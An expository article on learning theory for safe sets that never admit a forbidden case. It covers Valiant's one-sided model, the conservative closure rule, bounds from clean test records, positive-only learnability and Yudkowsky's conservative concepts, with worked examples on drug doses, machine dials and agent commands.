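# Learning a safe set from an oracle without admitting any forbidden case

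## The problem: one error is tolerated and the other is not

Learning a safe set is a problem in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data and how much data they need. A learner faces a collection of cases, such as doses of a drug or commands that a software agent might run. Some cases are safe and the rest are forbidden, but the learner doesn't initially know which. The cases that are actually safe make up the *safe set*. The learner looks at examples, asks an oracle questions, and finally declares some of the cases safe. Those cases make up its *certified set*, and it treats all others as forbidden.

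The *oracle* is whatever answers the learner's questions. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, one of the papers that founded the field, suggested a human expert, a database of past observations, a deduction system, or a mixture of these. The oracle could also be a simulator, a program verifier, or the world itself, if the learner tries a case and observes the result. In the basic kind of question, the *membership query*, the learner asks whether a particular case is safe.

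Such a learner can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a forbidden case that the learner declares safe, and a *false alarm* is a safe case that it treats as forbidden. The one-sided guarantee rules out missed violations but allows false alarms, which makes sense when a missed violation does much more harm. In drug dosing, for example, a toxic dose may kill a patient, while a dose slightly lower than she could have tolerated does her little harm.

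Learning theorists call safe cases "positive" because they are examples of the concept to be learned. Their "false positive" is a missed violation, and their "false negative" is a false alarm. Readers used to smoke detectors or medical screening, where "positive" means that the alarm went off, will read both terms backwards.

### The learner that forbids everything

A learner that forbids every case meets the one-sided guarantee without examining any cases or querying the oracle, because an empty certified set contains no forbidden case. A useful definition must exclude this learner.

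Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, faced this problem with a learner that can answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call it reliable if its "Yes" and "No" are never wrong. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable but worthless, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability it says "I don't know" on only a small share of cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the complementary quantity "coverage", the share of cases on which a classifier commits to an answer. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) treats the two lines of work as one idea under different names.

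El-Yaniv and Wiener's measure needs a small change for a safe set. *Coverage* here is the share of safe cases, weighted by how often they arise, that the learner certifies. Suppose nine cases in ten are forbidden, and a learner recognises all of them but answers "I don't know" to every safe case. The original measure gives this learner 90% coverage, but its coverage of the safe set is zero because it permits nothing. This is *over-restriction*, meaning coverage so low that the learner is of little use, even though it makes no forbidden errors. The threshold for over-restriction depends on what the learner is for.

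### Valiant's definition

Valiant's paper contains a definition that demands both things at once. Write S for the safe set, C for the certified set, and D for a probability distribution over safe cases that describes how often each one arises. Someone fixes two small numbers, ε and δ. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C ⊆ S  and  Pr(x ∉ C) ≤ ε for a case x drawn from D.

The left-hand condition requires the certified set C to lie inside the safe set, so no violations are missed. The right-hand condition limits false alarms by allowing at most a share ε of safe cases, measured by frequency, to fall outside C. Coverage is then at least 1 − ε.

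The learner can call two routines: one that Valiant named EXAMPLES, which returns safe cases at random from D, and ORACLE, which answers membership queries. It never receives a random forbidden case. Valiant pointed out that the learner needs the random safe cases because, if only one case were safe, a learner with only membership queries might have to search the whole domain to find it.

The learner must also succeed for every S in its *hypothesis class*, the sets it assumes could be the safe set, and for every distribution D over S. If d yes-or-no attributes describe each case, there are 2^d cases. A learner that queried every case would need about 10^15 queries when d = 50, so the definition requires the number of examples and queries to grow at most polynomially in d, 1/ε and 1/δ.

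Valiant used a single parameter h, with 1/h in place of both ε and δ. The version with separate ε and δ follows Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, also drops Valiant's requirements that the learner run in polynomial time and that its output belong to the hypothesis class.

Most textbooks credit Valiant's paper with a different model, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. In that model, the learner receives random cases of both kinds with correct labels and, with probability at least 1 − δ, must output a rule that misclassifies at most a share ε of cases (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). Servedio explains that neither ε nor δ can be zero, because the sample may miss very rare cases and an unlucky sample may mislead the learner entirely.

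PAC learning counts both errors in the same total, so all of a learner's allowed errors can be missed violations. If one case in two hundred is forbidden and ε is 1%, a learner that permits everything passes. When dangers are rare, this is more worrying than a learner that forbids everything. Valiant's definition keeps ε but applies it only to false alarms. He ruled out wrong "yes" answers because the classes in his paper did not need them, and did not present this as a matter of principle. He sketched the alternative that allows both errors in the next few lines.

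An error rate depends on the distribution D, whereas the condition C ⊆ S does not. Servedio illustrates this dependence with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. A PAC learner in that position has no guarantee. If C ⊆ S holds over all plants, including those in the forest, the learner would not poison itself, though it might go hungry because its coverage could fall sharply.

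### The conservative rule

A learner can be sure about cases it has never seen by ruling out hypotheses. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses consistent with everything observed so far, and the *closure* is the set of cases that every hypothesis in the version space classifies as safe. Under the conservative rule, the learner certifies only the cases in the closure.

The closure, which is the intersection of all the sets in the version space, never admits a forbidden case if the true safe set S is in the hypothesis class and every answer is correct. Under these assumptions, no observation can contradict S, so S always stays in the version space. An intersection lies inside each of the sets that form it, so the closure lies inside S. This argument doesn't use probability, and it holds after any number of observations.

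Certifying any case x outside the closure risks a missed violation. x is forbidden under at least one surviving hypothesis, and that hypothesis fits the evidence exactly as well as S does, so nothing the learner has observed can rule it out. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove the matching result for classifiers that may abstain. No strategy that guarantees zero error with certainty has larger coverage than the one that answers only where all surviving hypotheses agree.

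A learner that accepts a failure probability of δ could output a set slightly larger than the closure and risk including a forbidden case. This has limited benefit on finite domains. Hanneke and colleagues show that if any learner succeeds for a hypothesis class in Valiant's model, then a learner that asks well-chosen queries and outputs a closure also succeeds, with complexity that is still polynomial.

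Rivest and Sloan illustrate the rule with a learner that learns the American tax definition of a dependant. It keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples and classifies a case only when all the candidates agree. For a taxpayer's underage great-great-great-granddaughter, when every generation between them has died, it can output "I don't know".

The proof assumes that the class contains the true safe set S and that the oracle answers correctly. If either assumption is false, S may drop out of the version space, and the proof fails at its first step. A class containing every possible set would satisfy the first assumption, but the closure would then shrink to the cases the learner has already seen or queried, because any unseen case would be forbidden under some surviving hypothesis. The learner therefore needs a prior assumption about the shape of the safe set to certify unseen cases,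 and if that assumption is wrong, it may certify a forbidden one.

### Ten questions about a dose

Suppose doses of a drug run from 0 to 1, and every dose up to some unknown threshold θ is safe and every dose above it is forbidden. The hypothesis class consists of all intervals [0, t] with t between 0 and 1. Before any query, the closure contains only the dose 0, because it is the only dose in every interval.

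The learner uses bisection, starting with a query about 0.5. If the answer is "safe", θ is at least 0.5 and every smaller dose is also safe. If the answer is "forbidden", θ is below 0.5. Either answer halves the possible range for θ, and the learner next asks about the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten queries shrink the range to 1/2^10, or 1/1024.

Suppose θ = 0.7. The first five queries test the doses 0.5 (safe), 0.75 (forbidden), 0.625 (safe), 0.6875 (safe) and 0.71875 (forbidden). After the tenth query, the highest dose with a "safe" answer is 716/1024, about 0.6992, and the lowest with a "forbidden" answer is 717/1024, about 0.7002. The surviving hypotheses are the intervals that end between these two doses, and the conservative learner certifies their intersection, [0, 0.6992]. Its false alarms are the doses between 0.6992 and 0.7, a range less than 1/1024 wide, and it has no missed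 violations.

A learner that minimized only total error would put its cut in the middle of the remaining gap. This would halve the worst error to 1/2048, but the learner would permit toxic doses whenever θ lay in the lower half of the gap. In this example, the conservative learner needs only one more query to achieve the same worst error without permitting any toxic dose.

The example is favorable to the learner in two ways. Five of its ten queries concerned forbidden doses, which is harmless if the oracle is a simulator but dangerous if the only way to ask is to give someone the dose. Also, a strip 1/1024 wide is a small loss only if few prescriptions fall in it. Doctors may well prescribe close to the limit, and if every prescription fell inside the strip, coverage would be zero. This is why Valiant's learner draws random examples as well as asking questions. If it draws m safe doses from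 D and certifies everything up to the highest, it will leave more than a share ε of prescriptions uncertified only if all m draws miss the top ε of the distribution, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 1%, 299 draws bring that probability below 5%.

Thresholds form a very simple class. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this simplicity as the size of the largest group of cases that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label any single dose strictly between 0 and 1 as safe or forbidden, but no threshold makes the lower of two doses forbidden and the higher one safe, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals with two free ends have VC dimension 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three doses and leave out the middle one. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary PAC learning but not for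 Valiant's model, where Hanneke and colleagues exhibit a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can learn.

### Never, probably never, and rarely

Papers and product claims use similar words for promises of quite different strength.

The strongest guarantee is never to miss a violation. The threshold learner provides it, as does anyone who follows the conservative rule while its two assumptions hold. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this perfect learning and insist on the phrase "with certainty".

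A weaker promise is that, with probability 1 − δ, there is no missed violation. Read literally, Valiant's definition requires only this, because "with probability at least 1 − δ" applies to both the condition C ⊆ S and the condition on coverage. The probability is over the random sample and any random choices the learner makes. At δ = 5%, up to one training run in twenty may fail, and the definition doesn't limit how many forbidden cases the certified set then contains. The output need not show that the run failed.

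A promise that the miss rate is below ε is weaker still. It allows forbidden cases to stay in the certified set permanently, as long as they seldom come up. *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) uses a definition of this kind, "positive reliable" learning, in which the learner makes almost no false positive errors and as few false negative errors as it can. At a miss rate of one in a thousand, a million uses would produce about a thousand missed violations. A bound on the miss rate also offers little protection against someone who searches for forbidden cases, because the rate describes random draws.

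A miss rate also needs a denominator. If a learner certifies 1% of all cases and half of those are forbidden, its miss rate is 0.5% over all cases and 50% over certified cases. The second figure is the relevant one for anyone who relies on the certificate. El-Yaniv and Wiener define the risk of an abstaining classifier the same way, as the average error on accepted cases.

### What a clean test record supports

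Random testing can establish only a promise about the rate. Suppose that someone draws n cases at random from those that a learner certifies, as they arise in use, checks each against a correct oracle, and finds no violation. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

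p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact form for small medical trials. The approximation soon becomes good enough for most purposes:

| Clean tests | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
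| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean tests therefore support the claim "below 1%". The confidence level means that a certified set with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass 300 tests without a violation less than 5% of the time. No number of clean tests supports "zero", since the upper limit is above zero for every finite n. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) states formally that a record with no failures yields an estimate of zero but does not prove that the underlying probability is zero.

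In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule to readers of surgical reports, at a time when surgeons in the new field of endoscopic surgery were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In AI evaluation, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 components and computes an upper limit of 13.9%. It declares safety confirmed only because that limit is below a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance, and it explicitly does not conclude that the evaluator has no false positives.

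In the dose example, ten answers gave certainty about infinitely many doses, while here 300 answers give a percentage. The difference comes from the hypothesis class. A "safe" at 0.6992 shows that every lower dose is safe only because the learner has assumed that safe doses form an interval from zero. The tester assumes nothing about the shape of the safe set, so each clean test shows only that the tested case is safe.

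The tester's assumptions are statistical. The cases must be independent draws from the mix that will arise in use, so 300 near-copies of one test count for far fewer than 300. The tester must also choose n beforehand, because stopping when the record looks good requires a different and more demanding calculation. Even when these assumptions hold, testing cannot practically rule out rare violations, since supporting "below one in a million" takes about three million clean tests. Smaller clean records provide little evidence about low rates. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 520 clean prompts multiply the odds that a model's harm rate is one in a thousand, as against one in two thousand, by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence.

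## Theorems on learning from safe examples alone

Safe cases are often easy to collect, while forbidden ones may be rare, costly or missing from the records. Hanneke and colleagues quote Valiant's remark that one can reasonably discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes but might prefer not to do the same for non-elephants. A learner that has only safe examples draws them at random from D and must decide what to certify without querying an oracle or seeing a forbidden case.

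The conservative rule still applies, and the closure is now the intersection of all hypotheses that contain the examples. The only remaining question is how much of the safe set the closure covers. For some hypothesis classes it covers nearly all of the set after a few hundred examples, but for others it may never do so, however many the learner draws.

### The smallest box around the examples

Suppose a machine has two dials, one for temperature and one for pressure. Each dial has unknown lower and upper safe limits, which don't depend on the other dial's setting. The safe set is then a rectangle R with sides parallel to the axes, and the hypothesis class consists of all such rectangles. The smallest rectangle in the class that contains the examples lies inside every other one that contains them, so it is their closure. The learner only has to record the lowest and highest temperature and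 pressure it has seen.

The box always lies inside R, so the learner never misses a violation. Its false alarms are the settings inside R but outside the box. To bound their share, we slide each of R's four edges inward until it has swept out a strip that holds a share ε/4 of the safe cases, weighted by frequency. (This assumes that D is smooth enough for such strips to exist; a slightly longer argument removes the assumption.) If at least one example falls in each strip, the box reaches into all four, and every safe setting it leaves out lies within the strips. Their combined share is at most ε, so coverage is at least 1 − ε.

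One draw misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/4, and m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε/4)^m. The chance that they miss at least one of the four strips is at most four times as large:

4(1 − ε/4)^m ≤ 4e^(−εm/4).

The right-hand side is at most δ once

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05 the bound is 80 × ln 80, or about 350.6, so 351 examples suffice for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. The 5% chance of failure is only the chance that the box is too small, because the box lies inside R for every sample.

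The number of examples needed grows nearly linearly with the number of dials. A box over d dials has 2d faces, and the same argument gives (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) examples, which is 2,397 for ten dials at the same accuracy. The bound holds for every distribution D, provided the examples come from the mix of cases that will arise in use.

### Which hypothesis classes are learnable

For an arbitrary class, the number of examples depends on the sets that the learner may have to output, which are intersections of hypotheses and need not be hypotheses themselves. A learner that sees only safe examples can meet the one-sided guarantee exactly when the class of all finite intersections of hypotheses has finite VC dimension. Natarajan (1987) began this line of work with learners whose output must belong to the hypothesis class. Shvaytser (1990) and Kivinen (1995), in *Learning reliably and with one-sided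 error*, studied learners that may output any set. If each case is described by d yes-or-no attributes and the number of examples must be polynomial in d, the VC dimension of the intersections must also grow at most polynomially in d.

Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, showed that this VC dimension equals the *one-centred star number* of the original class, which is easier to picture. A star is a group of cases such that some hypothesis permits all of them and, for each case, some hypothesis forbids it and permits all the others. The star number is the size of the largest star.

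The proof starts with a star and any choice of its cases. Intersecting the hypotheses that each forbid just one of the chosen cases forbids exactly those cases within the star, so finite intersections can label the star in every possible way. For the converse, suppose that finite intersections can label k cases in every way. For each case x, some intersection forbids x and permits the other k − 1. Every hypothesis in that intersection permits those k − 1 cases, and at least one forbids x, so that hypothesis forbids only x among the k cases. Some hypothesis also permits all k cases, so they form a star.

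Stars also show why learning fails when the star number is infinite. Suppose that all k cases in a star are safe and equally likely. Any case the learner hasn't seen is forbidden under some surviving hypothesis, so within the star the closure contains only the cases already seen. The learner must therefore see 95% of the star to cover 95% of it. If stars can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough.

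The star number of boxes in the plane is four. The midpoints of a square's sides form a star, because for each midpoint there is a box that excludes it and contains the other three. Among any five points, at least one lies inside the smallest box around the others, so every box that contains the others also contains that point.

Half-planes fail this test. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, such as the safe settings of a machine with a limit on a weighted sum of temperature and pressure. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they are easy to learn in the ordinary PAC setting. But any number of points on a circle form a star, because a line can separate any one of them from the rest. The closure of a sample is its convex hull, the smallest convex region containing the examples. If all the safe cases that arise are spread continuously around a circle, the hull of m examples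 touches the circle only at those m points, so coverage is zero after any finite number of examples. Half-planes become learnable if the learner can also make membership queries.

The circle is a worst case. If the safe cases filled a disc evenly, the hull would eventually cover nearly all of them. But the guarantee has to hold for every D, because the learner isn't given D.

Only some rules built from yes-or-no attributes can be learned from safe examples alone. Suppose that 20 attributes describe each command a software agent might run, and a command is safe if it has every attribute on some unknown list, such as "reversible" and "sandboxed". Learning theorists call such a rule a monotone monomial or conjunction. The learner keeps the attributes that all its examples share and certifies the commands that have them all. An attribute that isn't on the true list stays in the learner's rule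 only if every example has it. The strip argument carries over with 20 attributes in place of four edges, and 2,397 examples are again enough. *Unlabelled Sample Compression Schemes for Intersection-Closed Classes and Extremal Classes* (2022) gives both boxes and monomials as examples of classes closed under intersection, meaning that an intersection of hypotheses is also a hypothesis.

Now suppose that a command is safe if it has *at least one* attribute on the unknown list. An example that is both reversible and sandboxed doesn't show which attribute made it safe. The 184,756 commands with exactly ten of the 20 attributes form a star, because a list of the ten attributes that one command lacks forbids only that command. Every other command in the group has at least one of those ten. A learner may therefore have to see about 175,500 different safe commands to reach 95% coverage. This number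 grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so these rules can't be learned in practice from safe examples alone.

### Reliable answers on both sides

Rivest and Sloan require their reliable learner, which may also answer "I don't know", to be as certain of a "No" as of a "Yes". It receives labelled examples of both safe and forbidden cases, and it must be able to prove that most forbidden cases are forbidden. A one-sided learner needs no such proof, because it forbids whatever it can't certify as safe.

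Kivinen obtained bounds for this model by reducing it to learning with one-sided error, and the results are mostly negative. No finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in two or more dimensions, and no polynomial number is enough to learn monotone monomials. The bounds still hold if the model is relaxed slightly to let the learner output, with low probability, a rule that misclassifies some cases. Kivinen's doctoral thesis, *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (1992), adds that the number of examples needed remains high even if the learner may assume that they come from the uniform distribution.

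The dial example shows the problem with rectangles. Suppose both dials run from 0 to 1, the safe rectangle runs from 0 to 0.1 on each, and half of all the cases that arise lie on the straight line between the settings (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), which are all forbidden. For any setting (a, 1 − a) on this line that the learner hasn't seen, the box that runs from 0 to a on one dial and from 0 to 1 − a on the other contains every safe setting and touches the line only at that point. This box fits all the evidence, so the learner can't answer "No". It must say "I don't know" about half of all cases, however many examples it has seen. This uncertainty is harmless for the one-sided learner, because it forbids those settings by default and they don't count towards its coverage.

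There is a smallest box around a set of safe examples, but there is no largest box that avoids a set of forbidden ones. Monomials have the same asymmetry. If the true list contains all 20 attributes, every command with exactly ten is forbidden. Yet each of these 184,756 commands would be safe under a list containing only its own ten attributes, and that list would forbid the rest of the group. The learner has to see a forbidden command of this kind before it can reliably answer "No" to it. Certifying only the safe side avoids the need for these examples with boxes and monomials, but for rules of the "at least one attribute" type, the safe side is the one that requires many examples.

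Rivest and Sloan avoid the obstacle with a teacher who splits a complicated concept into simple pieces and gives one lesson on each. In their tax example, a lesson might cover "my child or my parent" before the learner meets the full definition of a dependant. Each piece combines two attributes or earlier pieces with "and" or "or", so it has only a polynomial number K of candidate formulas. After about (K/ε) ln(K/δ) examples of a piece, the learner will probably have eliminated every candidate that differs from the truth on more than a share ε/K of cases. The remaining candidates then disagree on at most a share ε of cases, and the learner outputs "I don't know" only on those cases. The method requires a teacher who already understands the structure of the concept.

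### When the output must be one of the hypotheses

A half-plane learner that follows the conservative rule certifies a polygon, which isn't a half-plane. Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if its output always belongs to the hypothesis class and *improper* otherwise. A proper output has the structure that the safe set is assumed to have, which is useful if, say, the machine's controller accepts only a single linear limit.

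Natarajan found that the condition for proper learning with zero missed violations is that the class has finite VC dimension and contains the closure of every sample. He conjectured that the same condition applies to proper learners that see only safe examples but have to keep only their total error below ε. This requirement is much weaker, because the distribution now includes forbidden cases and all of the allowed error may come from missed violations.

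Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, refuted the conjecture with a class of sets of whole numbers. The hypotheses are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. If the true set is {1, 2, i} and i is so rare that the sample contains only 1s and 2s, the closure is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. Their learner instead outputs {1, 2, M}, with M drawn at random from N possible values. Each forbidden number has at most a 1/N chance of being M, so the expected share of cases wrongly permitted is at most 1/N. A large N keeps the learner's total error small.

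In terms of a safe set, this learner misses a violation almost every time. If N is 1,000, M is forbidden in at least 999 of 1,000 runs. The learner succeeds because it spreads its violations so thinly that no single one is likely to matter under D. The refutation therefore doesn't help anyone who needs C ⊆ S, and Natarajan's condition for that case stands.

Ben-David and colleagues replaced the conjecture with an exact condition. A class is properly learnable with small total error from safe examples alone if and only if it has finite VC dimension and *uniform exterior separability*. The second property requires that for every η > 0 there is a number M such that every sample has a list of M hypotheses that all contain the examples, and each case outside the closure is in at most a share η of them. A hypothesis picked at random from the list then contains any given case outside the closure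 with probability at most η. In the whole-number class, the list can be {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and so on.

The random choice needs few coin flips, but Ben-David and colleagues give a class that a randomized proper learner can learn and no deterministic one can. A deterministic learner can still learn the whole-number class by using the count of 1s in its sample in place of M. Ben-David and colleagues also show that Natarajan's condition again applies to *stable* learners, whose output must not change when further examples fall inside it.

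*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) studies proper learners that use no randomness. It describes a class of VC dimension 2 for which ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor refute that such a learner exists, assuming the axioms are consistent. The domain is an infinite set A plus infinitely many extra cases called markers. Each hypothesis is either a single case or all of A with one marker. After two different examples from A, the closure is A, which isn't a hypothesis. A proper learner must then output either a single case, which may lose nearly all coverage, or A with a guessed marker, which may be forbidden.

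To be safe on average, a deterministic learner must vary its guess from sample to sample. If A is large enough, a theorem of Erdős and Rado on infinite sets yields an infinite subset of A on which the learner responds the same way to every sample of distinct cases. An adversary can exploit this, for instance by making the marker the learner always guesses both common and forbidden. Whether A is large enough can depend on axioms beyond ZFC. The sizes at which failure is certain exceed any obtained by taking the power set of the real numbers finitely many times. On countable domains, a combinatorial condition settles the question. An improper learner succeeds on this class because, after those two examples, it certifies A and misses no violation.

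The conditions for learning from safe examples alone are as follows:

| Missed violations | Allowed output | Condition on the hypothesis class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any set | Finite intersections have finite VC dimension |
| None | A hypothesis | Finite VC dimension, and every closure is in the class |
| Within total error ε | Any set | Finite intersections have finite VC dimension |
| Within total error ε | A hypothesis, random choices allowed | Finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability |
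| Within total error ε | A hypothesis, no random choices | On countable domains, the previous condition, and the closure of each single case is in the class |

If the learner may output any set, tolerating some missed violations doesn't make any more classes learnable. A learner without forbidden examples has no evidence about cases outside the closure, and D may put half its weight on one such case. So the learner has to stay close to the closure even if it only needs to keep its total error small.

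### Conservative concepts

Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, led to a similar idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the explanatory wiki Arbital. The goal is to draw a simple boundary around a concept's positive instances while classifying as few instances as possible as positive. Suppose someone answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and conservative, and "primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated but more conservative. The bare list of 3, 5, 13 and 19 is conservative but not simple.

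Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that makes things as well as classifying them. It sees five burritos and five other objects, and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the examples need not exclude botulinum toxin, because none of the negative examples contained any. Adding a poisoned burrito as a negative example might exclude that poison but not ricin. Yudkowsky hoped that a narrow concept would exclude both, since none of the positive examples was poisonous, so nobody would have to think of every poison in advance.

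*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates conservative concepts with screwdrivers. After seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, the system should make a fairly average screwdriver, not an extremely tiny one that is cheaper to produce. Taylor and colleagues don't want the simplest possible concept, because it may admit tiny screwdrivers. They also don't want a perfectly minimal one, because the system might then accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it had seen and declare itself unable to make a new one. They suggest one possible definition, the set of instances that count as "unambiguously positive", but add that it isn't clear what a reasonable conservative concept is, or whether such concepts form a natural kind.

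For a fixed hypothesis class, the unambiguously positive cases are the closure of the examples, so the choice of class determines how many there are. In the number example, if the class contains only hypotheses of the form "odd numbers between a and b", the closure of the four examples has nine members. Adding "primes between a and b" to the class reduces it to seven. Adding "odd numbers between a and b without the digit 7" leaves 3, 5, 11, 13 and 19, of which only 11 is new. If the class contains every set of numbers, the closure is just the four examples, and the system can make nothing new. This last case is Taylor and colleagues' perfectly minimal concept, the most extreme form of over-restriction.

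A simplicity limit therefore has to define the hypothesis class, for example by excluding all rules above a certain length. The limit must be strict enough to exclude rules like "odd numbers between 3 and 19 except 11" for each possible exception, or every unseen case will be in doubt. It must also be loose enough to allow rules with the exceptions that matter. A burrito with ricin stays outside the closure only if some hypothesis in the class contains the five good burritos and excludes the one with ricin. Under the conservative rule, the designer doesn't have to collect poisoned examples, but still has to choose a language that can distinguish poisoned burritos from safe ones. Neither proposal explains how to find such a limit.

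If acceptable screwdrivers formed a box in the space of their measurements, the strip bound shows that 10,000 examples would be enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence on up to 34 measurements. Taylor and colleagues assume that the system receives detailed 3D scans, which contain far more numbers than that. Reducing each scan to a few important features, as they suggest, would lower the number of measurements, but it would remove the guarantee if two objects with the same features could differ in safety. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one, so the concept must cover the burritos themselves and not pictures of them.

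A system that chooses one narrow hypothesis instead of the closure faces the problem of proper learning again. "Primes between 3 and 19" permits 7 and forbids 9, while "odd numbers between 3 and 19 without the digit 7" permits 9 and forbids 7. Both fit the oracle's answers, so a system that settles on either one risks a missed violation. By Natarajan's theorem, picking a single simple concept can rule out missed violations only if the class of simple concepts contains every closure, which it may not.

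A commenter on the page suggested that the proposal amounts to a simple classifier with a large penalty on false positives, perhaps 100 times the usual weight. Such a penalty lowers the rate of missed violations among cases like those in training, but it doesn't help with a poison that never appeared there. In reply to a similar suggestion, Yudkowsky said that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

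Another reader, on Arbital, preferred to assign probabilities to the possible meanings of "burrito" and make the object most likely to be one. If every surviving hypothesis has nonzero probability, the cases in the closure are exactly those that are burritos with probability 1. The two methods agree as long as the closure contains something the system can make. When it doesn't, the conservative system makes nothing, while the probabilistic one still makes the most likely candidate, which may not be a burrito.

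Yudkowsky warned that even a simple and conservative concept might include dangerous instances, and that a powerful optimizer could seek them out. Under the conservative rule, this could happen only if the hypothesis class or the labels were wrong. One of his remedies is for the system to flag unusual steps in a plan for the user to check, which makes it a learner that asks for help when unsure.

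A more sceptical commenter on Arbital felt "hopeless" about an AI extending the concept of a burrito to new data as intended. The commenter thought the problem would be much easier if "burrito" meant whatever a particular identification process would accept, provided that people can actually run that process. Such a process is an oracle for membership queries.

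## Theorems on what queries add and what they cost

A learner that can query an oracle can settle cases its examples leave open. In this section we assume queries are harmless, as they are when the oracle is a simulator, a verifier or an expert who judges a described case.

Membership queries usually make a class easier to learn without changing which classes are learnable. Valiant's model is a rare exception, as Hanneke and colleagues showed. In that model, queries make half-planes learnable, but some classes that look much simpler remain unlearnable.

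### Certifying the examples

Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 safe doses of a drug with an unknown upper limit. A single query about the highest dose can replace the whole sample, because every hypothesis consistent with the answer "safe" must also contain the other 999 doses. For a machine with independent temperature and pressure dials, four queries are enough, about the examples with the lowest and highest temperature and the lowest and highest pressure.

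Hanneke and colleagues call such a strategy an *adaptive-query compression scheme*. Let E be a set of examples that at least one hypothesis contains. A scheme for E is a rule that chooses each query based on the earlier answers. The rule must ensure that, whichever hypothesis containing E supplies the answers, every hypothesis that agrees with them also contains E. The size of the scheme is the maximum number of queries it can make.

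Their theorem covers cases described by d yes-or-no attributes. A class is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when every such E has a scheme whose size is at most polynomial in d. For any other finite domain of N cases, log N replaces d. With a million cases, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so the limit on scheme size is a polynomial evaluated at about 20 rather than at a million.

The scheme only has to establish that the examples are safe without relying on the examples themselves. It doesn't have to identify the safe set, and many hypotheses may remain at the end. This is a weaker goal than in most earlier work on query learning, where the learner asks questions until one hypothesis remains.

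Each query must depend on the earlier answers. A scheme that asks 20 questions follows one path through a tree of possible questions that can have more than a million nodes. A learner that had to fix its list in advance might need to ask every question in the tree. But when a class is learnable from safe examples alone, a short fixed list is enough, and every query on it can be one of those examples.

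### Why short certificates are enough, and why they are necessary

Given a scheme of size q, the learner draws n safe examples, runs the scheme on them and certifies the closure of the answers. As before, the learner misses no violations because it certifies only the closure. The scheme also ensures that the closure contains all n examples.

Coverage follows from counting the sets that the learner could output. Each query concerns one of 2^d cases and has one of two answers, so there are at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) possible series of answers and no more than that many closures. A closure that leaves out more than a share ε of safe cases contains all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The chance that any such closure does so is at most δ once

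n ≥ ((d + 1)(q + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 20 attributes, a scheme of 40 queries and ε = δ = 0.05, about 12,000 examples are enough. The VC dimension of the hypothesis class doesn't appear in this bound.

For the converse, suppose some learner succeeds. We give it random draws from E and require its output to cover at least a third of E. The output probably contains no case that the true safe set excludes. But a certificate must hold for every hypothesis not yet ruled out, and the output may include a case that one of them excludes.

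Hanneke and colleagues rule out such gambles by setting the learner's failure probability to 1 divided by twice the number of hypotheses. The failure probabilities then sum to at most one half over all the hypotheses, so at least one sequence of random draws and choices works for every hypothesis that contains E. Fixing that sequence makes the learner deterministic. Its output lies inside every surviving hypothesis and therefore inside the closure, so the closure contains at least a third of E.

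The procedure sets those examples aside and starts again on the rest. Each round leaves at most two thirds of the remaining examples, so 35 rounds certify all of them when there are 20 attributes and at most 2^20 examples. Requiring a tiny failure probability multiplies the number of examples and queries by roughly the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. That logarithm grows no faster than d times the VC dimension. A learnable class must have a modest VC dimension, because learning a class of VC dimension v takes at least (v − 1)/9 examples or queries. The total is therefore polynomial in d.

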